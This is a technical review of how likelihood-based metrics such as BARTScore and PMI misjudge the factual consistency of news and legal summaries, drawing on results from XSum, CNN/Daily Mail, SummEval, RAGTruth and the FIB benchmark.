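Maynez and colleagues found in 2020 that 77% of the journalists' XSum summaries contained unsupported words, and later studies also found the problem to be widespread. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) found that about 150,000 of roughly 200,000 XSum training summaries named something absent from the article. Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, counted only unsupported dates, numbers and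 proper nouns, and found at least one in 46% of XSum's training summaries and 35% of CNN/Daily Mail's. Some additions are harmless background. In an example from *FEQA* (2020), the article mentions "Ms Wood" and the reference adds her first name, Leanne, and her position as leader of Plaid Cymru. Others are mistakes in the data. *PrefixNLI* (2025) shows an XSum article about a rowing race paired with a summary that reports an assault by a gang with baseball bats. The problem also occurs outside news. In *Tackling Hallucinations in Neural Chart Summarization* (2023), 20 of 50 reference descriptions of charts included information that was not in the chart.

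*Hallucinated but Factual!* also tested whether these references cause errors. It trained summarisers on different mixtures of clean and noisy XSum examples, keeping the total number fixed. As the share of noisy examples rose, the summaries contained fewer factual entities, while their ROUGE scores seemed to improve. Flores and Cohan found similar learning in summaries of medical reviews. Some references there contain the phrase "The evidence is current to" with a date that is not in the input. After fine-tuning, BART produced the same phrase with wrong dates. Such a sentence will score well because every word except the date is fixed.

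They then measured how probable the additions had become under BART. Loss is the negative of log-probability, so a higher loss means a less probable token. After one pass through the CNN/Daily Mail training data, unsupported names, dates and numbers had an average loss of 1.84, compared with 1.45 for supported ones in the same references. On XSum, BART assigned higher probability to the unsupported items, which had an average loss of 0.95, than to the supported ones, which averaged 1.35.

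The XSum figures may partly reflect memorisation. Flores and Cohan started from a BART model that other researchers had already trained on XSum, and they measured loss on training examples, where ordinary words in the references had a loss of only 0.05. Still, the reversal is a problem for the common practice of dropping high-loss training examples on the assumption that they are noisy. Dropping every XSum example with an unsupported item helped somewhat more, but it only reduced the share of generated summaries containing one from 77% to 69%.

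These results matter for the choice of scoring model. The usual BARTScore model was fine-tuned on CNN/Daily Mail, where unsupported additions are less frequent than in XSum and, by Flores and Cohan's measurement, still less probable than supported details. A version fine-tuned on XSum would probably penalize invented details less.

### Matched and shuffled documents

Song, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Model Intrinsic Features of Fine-tuning based Text Summarization Models for Factual Consistency*, measured how much BART's predictions depend on the document. They fed the model a summary token by token, once with the article it summarized and once with an unrelated article. Each time, they averaged the probabilities of the nouns, verbs and numbers, which carry most of the facts. They compared a BART model fine-tuned on CNN/Daily Mail with one fine-tuned on XSum, and tested both on Newsroom,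 a third collection of news summaries.

| Newsroom summaries | Fine-tuned on | Own article | Unrelated article | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive | CNN/Daily Mail | 0.775 | 0.085 | 11% |
| Extractive | XSum | 0.600 | 0.083 | 14% |
| Abstractive | CNN/Daily Mail | 0.222 | 0.058 | 26% |
| Abstractive | XSum | 0.198 | 0.057 | 29% |

Song and colleagues conclude that the XSum model is less sensitive to the document than the CNN/Daily Mail model. The difference is clear for extractive summaries but marginal for abstractive ones, and their entropy measurements show a similar pattern. Switching to an unrelated article raised entropy on extractive summaries by 2.5 for the CNN/Daily Mail model and 1.9 for the XSum model, but raised it on abstractive summaries by about 0.6 for both.

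The contrast between the two kinds of summary is more striking. Reworded summaries kept more than a quarter of their average probability without the relevant article. Because the figures average probabilities rather than their logarithms, a few words that are nearly certain given the preceding ones may account for much of this, but BARTScore also counts those words.

In one example, Song and colleagues paired an article about bee-eaters nesting in a quarry with an unrelated summary about a man who, on his first day in a new job, "was given a fairly simple brief" to "go make us a lot of money". After "a fairly simple", the XSum model's top five predictions were "task", "job", "assignment", "challenge" and "chore". After "a lot of", they were "honey", "bread", "tea", "coffee" and "money". Apart from "honey", which may reflect the article's mention of bee-eaters, the model based these predictions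 on the summary's preceding words and made little use of the article.

They also asked which training summaries encourage this habit. They estimated each XSum summary's loss without the document, using GPT-2 fine-tuned on summaries alone, and its loss with the document, using BART. The difference is the gain from the document, an estimate of the mean PMI. They then trained BART eight times on the half of the data with the larger gain and eight times on the other half. The larger-gain models averaged 21.40 on QuestEval, a consistency metric based on generating and answering questions, and the smaller-gain models averaged 20.77. When they split the data by the loss without the document instead, models trained on the less predictable summaries scored 21.24 and those trained on the more predictable ones scored 20.86. These gaps are small but well outside the variation between runs. On CNN/Daily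 Mail, splitting by the gain made almost no difference.

One article reported that six pupils had joined a new lightsaber academy, but a model trained on the more predictable half of XSum wrote that "hundreds of people" were taking part. "Hundreds of people are taking part in" is a very common way to begin a news story.

### Token probability as an error detector

Unsupported tokens do have lower probabilities on average. In van der Poel and colleagues' reference summaries, BART's log-probabilities averaged −2.48 for unsupported tokens and −2.15 for supported ones. Koh, Ju and colleagues give stronger evidence in favour of likelihood in *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?* (2022). They had annotators check 4,190 sentences from machine summaries of scientific papers and government reports, and BARTScore was the best of the factuality metrics they tested. They attribute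 this to summarisers generating errors with lower probability.

This is compatible with the mechanism described above, because most of the low probability falls on a single token, the first of the unsupported passage. In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) studied RAGTruth, a collection of model-written answers, data descriptions and news summaries in which people have marked the unsupported passages. They recomputed the token probabilities of four models, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2. Entropy and perplexity separated the first token of an unsupported passage from supported tokens with an area under the ROC curve close to 0.8. For later tokens in the passage, no measure scored much above 0.5, the level expected from guessing. The typical passage was six to eight tokens long, so most unsupported tokens were later ones. Even the first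 token was easy to detect in some responses and hard in others.

Averaging then hides most of the signal from the first token. In van der Poel and colleagues' figures, the log-probability of an unsupported token is on average 0.33 lower than that of a supported one, and the averages imply that unsupported passages are about nine tokens long. If a 25-token summary contains one such passage, its mean log-probability falls by $9 \times 0.33 / 25 = 0.12$, half the drop of 0.24 caused by three harmless synonyms in the earlier example.

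Whether a person or a model made the error also matters. In the XSum references, journalists supplied the unsupported facts, often from knowledge that the model did not have. A summariser's own errors are in its output because beam search kept them as probable. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *BUMP*, found that leading summarisers assign lower probability to errors written by people than to the errors in benchmarks of machine summaries. Tests that use human-written errors may therefore make likelihood look more useful than it is on a good model's output.

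Results can be worse when one model scores another's text. In *CORTEX*, Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026) used three open-weight models to score RAGTruth's answers to everyday questions. They ranked tokens by negative log-likelihood, with the retrieved documents in the input, and the area under the curve was 0.47. On average, the unsupported tokens were slightly more probable than the supported ones. For whole answers, the figures were between 0.52 and 0.61. These numbers from question answering may not hold for summaries, but they show that a low-probability token is not a dependable sign of an error.

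CORTEX itself is a classifier that compares a model's internal representation of each token with and without the documents, and it reached 0.92 to 0.94. Most of its improvement over likelihood seems to come from learning from labelled errors rather than from the comparison, since an older classifier that also learned from labels, but used only the representations with the documents, reached 0.88 to 0.89.

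Other recent work tries to extract more information from the probabilities themselves. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) combines the mean and maximum entropy of an answer, so that one very uncertain position still affects the score of a long text. On eight question-answering benchmarks, the combination outperformed every other method that needs only one pass and the output probabilities. *Detecting Token-Level Hallucinations Using Variance Signals* (2025), which includes XSum in its tests, generates several outputs and flags tokens whose log-probability varies widely between them. Both methods suit errors that begin with a guess, but they probably would not catch an addition that a model has learned to make confidently every time.

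### Errors that escape most easily

Invented details were by far the most common errors in the XSum summaries that Maynez and colleagues studied, so they probably make up most of the errors that a likelihood score misses. But the score seems more likely to miss an individual error if that error reuses material from the document, because the document then raises the probability of the wrong words as well as the right ones.

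*Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (Yamada and Arase, 2026) offers the clearest evidence. Its detector hides each word of the output and predicts it from the input, on the assumption that supported words should be predictable from the document. Generation likelihood relies on a similar assumption, but unlike generation likelihood, the detector also uses the words after the gap and was trained on labelled errors. In a hand-checked sample of RAGTruth outputs, it missed 12 of 71 words that added baseless information and 32 of 41 words that contradicted the input. On news summaries overall, it caught 38% of the unsupported text, and fewer than half of its flags were right.

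*BUMP* provides similar evidence. Ma and colleagues had crowd workers create 889 pairs of summaries by introducing a single error into CNN/Daily Mail reference summaries. In one pair, the article reports a haul of drugs worth more than $105 million and a separate seizure of nearly 250 kilograms of cocaine. The altered summary values the first haul at $250 million. A scoring model has encoded "250" from the article, so it may not give the wrong figure a very low probability. All the metrics they tested struggled with intrinsic errors like this one. BARTScore was among the most reliable at scoring an altered summary below its original, where the rest of the wording is identical. But it was poor at separating altered summaries from originals once they were pooled, as a threshold must do.

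Swapped names are probably among the errors that are hard to detect from likelihood. *ED-FAITH* (2022) trained BARTScore's model to give low probability to corrupted summaries of conversations. Of the three kinds of corruption it tried, training on swapped names improved agreement with human ratings the most, and training on hallucinated content improved it the least. This may be because the original model was worst at detecting swaps, or because swaps were the most realistic of the artificial errors.

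Errors in numbers and names also persist after attempts to remove the prior. Chae and colleagues checked the summaries that their keyword method produced for 500 XSum articles and found errors in 232. In 57 of these, the keywords suited the article but the summary got a number, a name or a statistic wrong. Keywords that identify a story as being about the economy help to discount "warning" but not to choose between 2% and 3%.

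The evidence on negation is less direct. BARTScore gave He et al.'s negated summaries lower scores than the originals, but the test made only that comparison. Nobody seems to have measured how often a negated summary passes a threshold set on unrelated documents.

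## Accurate summaries that receive low scores

Likelihood can also give accurate summaries low scores. Summary C, "Eastbrook baths will shut in March over a £2 million repair bill", was accurate but scored below an inaccurate summary that used familiar words. False alarms like this happen when a summary has a low prior probability and the document does not raise it enough to compensate.

### Rare names, figures and technical terms

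A low prior barely lowers a summary's score if the document offsets it. Suppose the Eastbrook item had named the council leader as Ottoline Achterberg. A model would give that name almost no probability without the item, but it can copy the name when the item is provided. Only the first token is then hard to predict, because the sentence could have begun in many other ways.

The document raises a summary's likelihood less when it expresses the same thing in different words. Suppose an article says a man had a heart attack, and the summary calls it a myocardial infarction. The two tokens of "heart attack" might have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.95, while "myocardial infarction" takes four tokens with probabilities of 0.01, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. If the summary has 18 other tokens with a mean log-probability of −1, the technical term lowers the overall mean from −0.94 to −1.04. This is most of the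 0.15 by which a false word lowered the mean in the earlier example, although the two terms mean the same thing.

The effect can be large enough to reverse a ranking. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) asked GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, for the most populous nation in North America. GPT-3 gave the right answer, "USA", a higher probability than "Canada", but it gave "Canada" the higher probability when they rewrote the right answer as "U.S. of A."

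Flores and Cohan found that, on XSum, even names, dates and numbers supported by the source were much less probable than ordinary words. Memorisation probably exaggerates this gap, but the gap is still indirect evidence that a summary full of correct details will often score below a vaguer one.

### Broken grammar

The summary "Eastbrook council vote close swimming pool in March" is ungrammatical but consistent with the item it summarizes. It should therefore get a good consistency score, but its grammar will probably lower its likelihood score.

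In three tests, He et al. damaged the reference summaries of 100 CNN/Daily Mail stories in increasing amounts, by deleting articles such as "the", deleting prepositions or putting verbs in their base form ("She go to the office"). A metric passed if its score kept falling as the damage increased. BARTScore's document-to-summary version passed all three tests. A measure of general quality should behave this way, but these edits hardly change the facts, so each drop in score makes a consistency measure more likely to flag an accurate summary as inconsistent.

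The penalty does not follow readability very closely either. In another test, He and colleagues repeated a summary's last four tokens at its end. Ten copies lowered the mean log-probability from −1.38 to −1.49, but 30 copies raised it to −1.09, well above that of the undamaged summary, because the model gave a high probability to further copies of a phrase already repeated many times. Likelihood scoring can therefore lower a summary's score for a missing "the" and raise it for a long run of repetition.

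A grammatical sentence can also score lower than an ungrammatical one, as Hu and colleagues showed. As a control, *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) paired improbable grammatical sentences with probable ungrammatical ones to check that a classifier was detecting grammar rather than probability.

### Many wordings for one fact

Even with a perfect representation of the document, a model must divide its probability among all the ways of stating a fact. Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition. In their main example, the question is what a man should use to submerge himself in water, and "whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option. A model may assign high probability to the concept of a bath but put most of it on "bathtub", which is not an option.

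Suppose a summary of the Eastbrook item begins "Eastbrook swimming pool", and a model gives the next two tokens these probabilities (the numbers are invented):

| Continuation | Probability | Mean log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| will close | 0.40 | −0.46 |
| is closing | 0.22 | −0.76 |
| will shut | 0.15 | −0.95 |
| faces closure | 0.02 | −1.96 |
| is shutting | 0.01 | −2.30 |
| **All wordings for closing** | **0.80** | |
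| stays open | 0.07 | −1.33 |
| is saved | 0.03 | −1.75 |
| **All wordings for staying open** | **0.10** | |
| Anything else | 0.10 | |

The model assigns closure eight times the probability of survival. Yet "stays open" has more than three times the probability of "faces closure", because "stays open" is the usual way to state the error, while "faces closure" is a less common way to state the truth. If 2% of writers would choose "faces closure", then 0.02 is the correct probability, so a more accurate model would not solve the problem.

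For a fact $f$ and a sentence $y$ that expresses it,

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \log p(f \mid x) + \log p(y \mid f, x)$$

if the sentence can express only that fact. Consistency concerns the first term. If there are $K$ equally likely wordings, the second term is $-\ln K$, however certain the model is of the fact. A 20-token summary with ten places where either of two words would do has 1,024 wordings, which lowers its mean log-probability by $\ln 1024 / 20 = 0.35$. A wrong summary also has competing wordings, so the ranking goes wrong mainly when the accurate summary has more of them or uses one of the rarer ones.

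Holtzman and colleagues measured the effect with the prompt "The bar closed because". GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a total log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, making the first roughly 55 times as probable, though both are sensible answers. They then put each time first and scored only the words "the bar closed" after it. Because the scored words were now the same, different wordings no longer competed, and both versions had a log-probability of about −12.

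They think competition is the main reason plain probability does badly on multiple-choice questions, but their results only partly support this. Reversing a whole set of cause-and-effect questions improved accuracy for four of eight model sizes, left one unchanged and lowered it for three, including the largest, whose accuracy fell from 85.2% to 83.6%. The reversed sentences were less natural, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

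The most direct evidence about summaries comes from *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025). The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite human-written summaries without changing their meaning, then compared the scores before and after. The documents were too long for BART, so they scored each summary sentence against the most similar passages and kept the highest score. They converted log-probabilities to probabilities, which puts BARTScore on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the average BARTScore and MiniCheck scores for 351 summaries of judgments from the European Court of Human Rights. MiniCheck is a classifier trained to decide whether a document supports a sentence.

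| Version of the legal summaries | BARTScore | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Some words replaced with synonyms | 0.07 | 0.83 |
| Made more concise | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| Paraphrased | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| Less varied vocabulary | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Simpler sentences | 0.11 | 0.85 |

Replacing words with synonyms cut BARTScore by more than half but barely changed MiniCheck's scores. The drop in BARTScore is roughly 0.8 per token in log probability, several times the effect of one false word among twenty. An entailment model found that only 1.3% of the sentences with synonyms and 0.4% of the paraphrased ones contradicted the original, though no human checked the rewritten summaries. BARTScore changed much less on summaries of science fiction stories and computer science papers, where the original summaries averaged only 0.03 and had little room to fall.

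Rare words cannot fully explain the drop in score, because simpler sentences and a less varied vocabulary also lowered it, even though they should, if anything, have a higher prior. The legal summaries probably reuse phrases from the judgments, and any rewriting breaks that match. BARTScore's bias toward copied text would then explain part of the drop.

Two obvious remedies have not worked well. The first is to train the scoring model on paraphrases. When Yuan and colleagues did this, BARTScore's correlation with human consistency judgements rose slightly on *SummEval*, from 0.38 to 0.40, but fell from 0.74 to 0.68 on another set of CNN/Daily Mail summaries and from 0.18 to 0.07 on XSum summaries. They point out that a summary is not a paraphrase of its document, so the model learns the wrong relationship from this training.

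The other remedy is to generate several paraphrases and keep the highest score. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) tested this on multiple-choice science questions. The best paraphrase typically raised the log-likelihood of right and wrong answers by similar amounts, with gaps under 0.3. For a small model on the easier English questions, wrong answers gained 1.79 and right ones 1.50, and accuracy fell by 1.9 points. On harder questions in Spanish, right answers gained slightly more than wrong ones (1.83 against 1.71), and accuracy rose by 4.0 points. This method might raise the scores of accurate summaries that are awkwardly worded, but it would probably also raise the scores of inaccurate ones that are awkwardly worded.

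Newer factuality metrics are also biased against paraphrase, though likelihood is biased for a particular reason. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, found this bias against heavily paraphrased outputs in five leading metrics.

### House style and length

How a scoring model divides probability among wordings depends on its training data. A model fine-tuned on CNN/Daily Mail assigns higher probability to several short highlights, and one fine-tuned on XSum favors a single introductory sentence. Both assign lower probability to an accurate summary written in another style.

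In *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*, Liu, Moosavi and Lin (2023) compared 20 likelihood scorers, including several versions of BART and T5, another pretrained sequence-to-sequence model. The table gives each scorer's Spearman correlation with expert consistency ratings on a small set of *SummEval* summaries, all of CNN/Daily Mail articles.

| Scoring model | No summarization fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on CNN/Daily Mail | Fine-tuned on XSum |
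|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | 0.11 | 0.23 | −0.10 |
| BART-large | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| T5-small | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| T5-base | 0.53 | 0.25 | – |
| T5-large | 0.48 | – | −0.11 |

Every model fine-tuned on XSum did worse than the same model without that fine-tuning, and two had slightly negative correlations. Likely reasons are that the styles differ and that training on XSum makes models assign higher likelihood to unsupported details. Fine-tuning on the matching style helped BART but hurt T5. Liu and colleagues warn that the sample is too small to choose the best scorer, but the gap between correlations of 0.48 and −0.11 is hard to dismiss.

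Some of the style effect is related to length. In a larger comparison, using summaries of 500 CNN/Daily Mail articles and 500 XSum articles, Liu and colleagues found that most BART and GPT scorers gave longer summaries higher scores, while T5 scorers and those fine-tuned on XSum tended to give shorter ones higher scores. The longest summaries included those from BART models without summarization fine-tuning. BART was originally trained to reconstruct damaged passages, so these summaries probably contained a lot of copied text, which may partly explain why longer summaries scored higher.

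Averaging could also favour long summaries. If the first token has a log-probability of −4 and every later token −1, a 10-token summary averages −1.30 and a 50-token summary −1.06. Summing the log-probabilities instead creates a much stronger bias towards short summaries. The CNN/Daily Mail references that He and colleagues scored had a mean of −1.38 per token and a total of about −83, so a summary half as long with the same mean would total about −41.

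The effect of length is not uniform, however. When He and colleagues cut off the ends of reference summaries, BARTScore did not reliably fall, so a complete summary can score below its own opening. They count this as a failure because the shortened summary is missing information. It also matters for judging consistency, because the full summary may be flagged as inconsistent even though it is as accurate as the shorter version.

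Length bias is common in other summary metrics too. In *Length Does Matter*, Guo and Vosoughi (2023) tested 14 of them, though not BARTScore, on output from three summarisers and three datasets. They compared summaries whose articles and references had similar lengths. Because longer summaries might be better, they also shuffled the summaries so that each metric scored a summary against an unrelated reference.

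They then estimated how the scores would change if each summary moved up ten percentiles in length. On CNN/Daily Mail, ROUGE-1 rose by 0.72 points out of 100 with the correct references and by 0.46 with the unrelated ones, so much of the increase did not reflect quality. BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of words, rose by 0.27 with the correct references but fell by 0.42 with the unrelated ones. These results are only indirect evidence about likelihood, because most of the 14 metrics measure overlap with a reference.

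### Summaries from the scoring model itself

A summariser that uses beam search looks for text to which it assigns a high probability. If the same model then scores summaries by their likelihood, it uses much the same criterion again, which puts summaries from other sources at a disadvantage, however accurate they are.

He and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of BART and two of T5 on CNN/Daily Mail. Each model then generated summaries and scored those from all four models. The last column of the table gives each model's approximate score for the human-written references, converted from the reported perplexities.

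| Scoring model | BART-base summaries | BART-large summaries | T5-small summaries | T5-base summaries | Human references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | **−0.270** | −0.361 | −0.367 | −0.392 | −1.46 |
| BART-large | −0.357 | **−0.278** | −0.390 | −0.389 | −1.30 |
| T5-small | −0.359 | −0.397 | **−0.227** | −0.362 | −1.59 |
| T5-base | −0.335 | −0.344 | −0.331 | **−0.226** | −1.34 |

All four models scored their own summaries highest, by margins of 0.08 to 0.13. At most one of these rankings can be right. He and colleagues conclude that the bias extends to other sizes of the same model, but their results give little evidence of this. T5-base preferred T5-small's summaries to BART-base's by only 0.004, and T5-small slightly preferred BART-base's summaries to T5-base's. BART-large showed the clearest family preference, favoring BART-base's summaries by about 0.03.

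The gap between machine and human summaries is far larger, at about 0.9 or more in every row. Part of it reflects real errors, because some CNN/Daily Mail references contain unsupported details. But accurate human summaries would probably also score well below machine ones, because a summariser chooses probable words and a journalist has no reason to. This makes likelihood hard to use for comparing people with models.

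Liu and colleagues found self-preference across a wider range of models, and it was stronger when the scorers used the source document than when they used a reference summary. Scores also depended on whether the scorer and summariser shared fine-tuning data. T5 scorers fine-tuned on XSum gave higher scores to summaries from BART trained on XSum than to those from T5 without fine-tuning, even for CNN/Daily Mail articles. Liu and colleagues rescaled each scorer's results from 0 for the lowest-scoring summariser to 1 for the highest, which makes the rankings easy to compare but hides how large the preferences are.

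A difference in quality could explain why one scorer prefers a summariser, but not why scorers disagree. On *SummEval*, experts gave the BART and T5 summaries almost the same average rating across four qualities, 4.57 and 4.52 out of 5. BART scorers nevertheless favoured BART, while some T5 scorers favoured T5. Models prompted to grade summaries vary more in how they rate their own. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) found that Claude-3.5-Sonnet favoured its own summaries, while Llama-3.1-70B rated its own lower.

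### Why one threshold cannot fix both mistakes

A better threshold would not solve these problems. Summary C was accurate and scored −1.8, while Summary D was wrong and scored −1.5, so any threshold low enough to pass C also passes D. The same is true whenever an inconsistent summary outscores a consistent one.

The decomposition shows where such pairs come from. A summary passes a threshold $c$ if

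$$\text{mean PMI} \ge c - \text{mean prior}$$

With a threshold of $c = -1.6$, a summary with a prior of −2.6 needs a gain of 1.0 from the document to pass, whereas one with a prior of −5.0 needs 3.4. D passes with a gain of 1.1, and C fails with a gain of 3.2. A single likelihood threshold therefore requires less evidence from the document the more ordinary the summary is.

For a larger invented example, suppose that among equally ordinary summaries, consistent ones score −1.4 on average and inconsistent ones −2.2, with both groups normally distributed and a standard deviation of 0.4 in each. A threshold that flags 10% of the consistent summaries then misses 24% of the inconsistent ones. Now suppose the summaries also differ in wording and subject, in ways that the document does not offset, which adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 0.8. The total standard deviation becomes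 $\sqrt{0.4^2 + 0.8^2} = 0.89$. To keep false alarms at 10%, the threshold has to fall from −1.91 to −2.55, and it now misses 65% of the inconsistent summaries. The added variation in the prior makes the two groups' scores overlap more, even though the average difference between them hasn't changed.

The long-document results suggest that such variation can be large. In Mujahid and colleagues' data, the unedited human summaries averaged 0.16 for legal judgments but 0.03 for both science fiction and computer science, a difference of about 1.7 in natural logarithms. A threshold of 0.05 would be above the average for science fiction and computer science, but below the average for legal summaries even after synonyms had halved their scores. Not all of this difference comes from the prior, because BARTScore received only selected passages, which may have lacked the evidence for some sentences.

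Separate thresholds for law and fiction would correct for the difference between those collections if someone had labelled enough examples of each. They would not help with two summaries of the same judgment, one in the court's phrases and the other in plain English. There, the threshold would have to vary with each summary's prior, which is equivalent to changing the score.

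## Sentences copied from the document

Mujahid and colleagues found that rewording a summary can sharply lower its BARTScore even if the meaning stays the same. But text copied word for word from the document scores very well, even when taking it out of context has changed its meaning.

### How a copied sentence can mislead

Suppose the Eastbrook item had one more sentence at the end: "Its chair called the decision a disgrace." The sentence before it is about the residents' group, so "its chair" means the group's chair. An extractive summariser might pick the first and last sentences:

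- **E.** Eastbrook council voted on Tuesday to close the town's swimming pool in March. Its chair called the decision a disgrace.

Every word of E is in the item, but a reader will think that the council's own chair attacked the vote.

Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, checked 1,600 summaries that 16 extractive systems had produced from 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles. They found at least one problem of this kind in 30.3% of the summaries.

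| Problem | What goes wrong | Share of summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect coreference | A word such as "its" or "that" refers to something different than in the article | 3.9% |
| Incomplete coreference | Such a word has no clear referent | 15.4% |
| Incorrect discourse | A connective or sentence fragment attaches to the wrong statement | 1.1% |
| Incomplete discourse | A word such as "but" lacks the statement it contrasts with | 10.7% |
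| Other misleading information | The selection gives a wrong impression | 4.9% |

One of their articles reports that most people who try to climb Everest fail, that climbers leave tons of rubbish behind, and that an Indian army team plans to collect some of it. One system left out the rubbish and went straight from the failed climbs to "That's why an experienced climbing group" is going up. Another joined the fragments "More than 200 climbers have died" and "to clean up the trash", although the climbers had died trying to reach the summit. A third began with "But they do leave their trash", so the reader can't tell who "they" are or what "but" contrasts with.

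The simplest system, which takes an article's first three sentences, had the fewest problems. The two systems that chose text to maximise ROUGE against the reference summary had the most, partly because they often took sentences from the middle of an article.

Only the two "incorrect" types add a claim that does not follow from the article. Zhang and colleagues regard summaries with an incomplete coreference or discourse as entailed, though ambiguous. An unexplained "he" may confuse the reader but adds no unsupported claim. This distinction matters greatly for the benchmark described below.

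Catching an error like the one in E requires working out what "its" refers to in each text and comparing the answers. Zhang and colleagues' checker, ExtEval, does this with a coreference model. It flagged 32 summaries for incorrect coreference, and 28 of them had the problem, but it missed more than half of all such cases. Zhang and colleagues did not test likelihood scores.

### Why copying earns a high probability

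A scoring model can predict the second sentence of E without identifying what "Its" refers to. The phrase "Its chair" occurs once in the item, followed by "called the decision a disgrace". Once the decoder has those two words, it can copy the rest from the item. BART was pretrained to restore damaged passages, which heavily rewarded this kind of copying.

Suppose "Its" has a probability of 0.02, "chair" 0.6, "called" 0.9, and each of the five remaining tokens (counting the full stop) 0.98. The mean log-probability is then −0.58, even though the first token was improbable. An accurate rewording such as "The campaigners' leader condemned the vote" has far fewer high-probability tokens to raise its mean, since several wordings are plausible at nearly every step.

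Subtracting the prior does not remove this advantage. If the copied sentence has an average log-probability of −3.0 per token without the document, its mean PMI is 2.4 out of a possible 3.0. Copied text comes close to the maximum PMI its prior allows because the document makes nearly every token almost certain. The misleading "its" gets no extra penalty because the item uses the same word.

### The FIB benchmark

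*Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization* (Tam, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2022) measures a language model's accuracy as the share of summary pairs in which it scores the consistent summary above the inconsistent one, so guessing gives 50%. The paper's Factual Inconsistency Benchmark (FIB) has 3,124 pairs from 500 XSum articles and 457 from 96 CNN/Daily Mail articles.

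The consistent summaries are human-written references. Two annotators checked each one and made small edits to any that contained unsupported information. They edited about 90% of the XSum references and 30% of the CNN/Daily Mail ones. The inconsistent XSum summaries were generated by seven abstractive summarisers. The inconsistent CNN/Daily Mail summaries come from 15 of the extractive systems that Zhang and colleagues had studied, and the labels come from that study.

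Tam and colleagues tested 23 models from six families, with between 1 billion and 176 billion parameters. They gave each model the article in three ways: alone, after the word "Summarize", and inside a sentence beginning "The summary of". They report the median of the three results. Their default score is the mean PMI per token. They print it as

$$\frac{1}{T} \log \sum_{t=1}^{T} P(s_t \mid d, s_{<t}) - \frac{1}{T} \log \sum_{t=1}^{T} P(s_t \mid s_{<t})$$

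where $d$ is the document and $s$ is a summary of $T$ tokens. The sums should be outside the logarithms:

$$\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(s_t \mid d, s_{<t}) - \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(s_t \mid s_{<t})$$

The difference matters because adding probabilities before taking the logarithm would almost hide a very improbable token. For example, 0.9 + 0.0001 is hardly more than 0.9. The second form matches their description of the score as an average over tokens, so the first is presumably a misprint.

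On XSum, BLOOM, the largest model at 176 billion parameters, scored the consistent summary higher in 72.4% of pairs. Size made only a modest difference. OPT's rate rose from 69.7% at 1.3 billion parameters to 75.1% at 175 billion, and the 3-billion-parameter version of BLOOM reached 72.6%. T0 and FLAN-T5, whose training included XSum, did worse, at 47% to 64%. Tam and colleagues suggest that these models had learned from XSum's unsupported references. Another test supports this explanation. When they paired each edited reference with its unedited original, BLOOM scored the edited one higher in 84.9% of cases, but the larger T0 model did so in only 29.6%.

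On CNN/Daily Mail, where the inconsistent summaries were copied from the article, no model exceeded 18% accuracy. Tam and colleagues report BLOOM's accuracy as 9.6% in their text and 9.2% in their detailed results. All 23 models date from 2022 or earlier, so current models may score differently.

Many of the 457 "inconsistent" extracts in FIB may contain only claims that the article supports, so the 9.6% does not show that BLOOM accepts false statements nine times out of ten if they are copied. Zhang and colleagues found incorrect coreference or discourse in at most 81 of all their summaries. Even if all of those are in FIB, at least 376 of the 457 extracts, or 82%, count as inconsistent because they are incomplete or misleading in some other way.

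The models also gave higher scores to copied summaries that had no such problem. BLOOM scored the reference above a consistent extract in only 10.8% of pairs, close to the 9.2% for inconsistent extracts. The low accuracy therefore mainly reflects a bias towards copied text. Pairing a consistent extract with an inconsistent one from the same article would be a fairer test of whether models detect the errors, but FIB has no such pairs.

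### Four ways to score the same pairs

Tam and colleagues compared the total and the mean per token for both log-likelihood and PMI. BARTScore uses mean log-likelihood. Some of the wrong summaries were the original, unedited references. Others were synthetic errors, made by the method that Kryściński and colleagues used to train FactCC, which takes a correct summary and either negates a verb or swaps a name, date, number or pronoun for another one from the article. The table shows how often BLOOM scored the checked reference above each alternative.

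| Score | XSum, machine error | XSum, unedited reference | XSum, synthetic error | CNN/DM, inconsistent copy | CNN/DM, consistent copy | CNN/DM, synthetic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total log-likelihood | 48.6% | 70.6% | **98.5%** | **16.6%** | 16.7% | **98.3%** |
| Mean log-likelihood | 32.1% | 26.5% | 97.8% | 1.8% | 0.3% | 93.8% |
| Total PMI | 59.3% | 53.0% | 72.9% | 2.4% | 0.5% | 69.7% |
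| Mean PMI | **72.4%** | **84.9%** | 75.1% | 9.2% | 10.8% | 79.3% |

(Bold marks the best score in each column where the alternative is inconsistent.)

Mean PMI did best on real machine errors, and the form of score used in BARTScore did worst. The four scores ranked in the same order for OPT-175B and T0. With mean log-likelihood, BLOOM gave the wrong summary the higher score about two-thirds of the time.

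Length probably explains part of that result. Most edits to the XSum references shortened them by removing details, and mean log-likelihood can penalise short summaries. In one case, the annotators cut a sentence about a five-year-old girl, her dead father and a ditch to "A girl has been found in a crashed car." Mean log-likelihood favoured the edited references over the originals only 26.5% of the time, while total log-likelihood favoured them 70.6% of the time.

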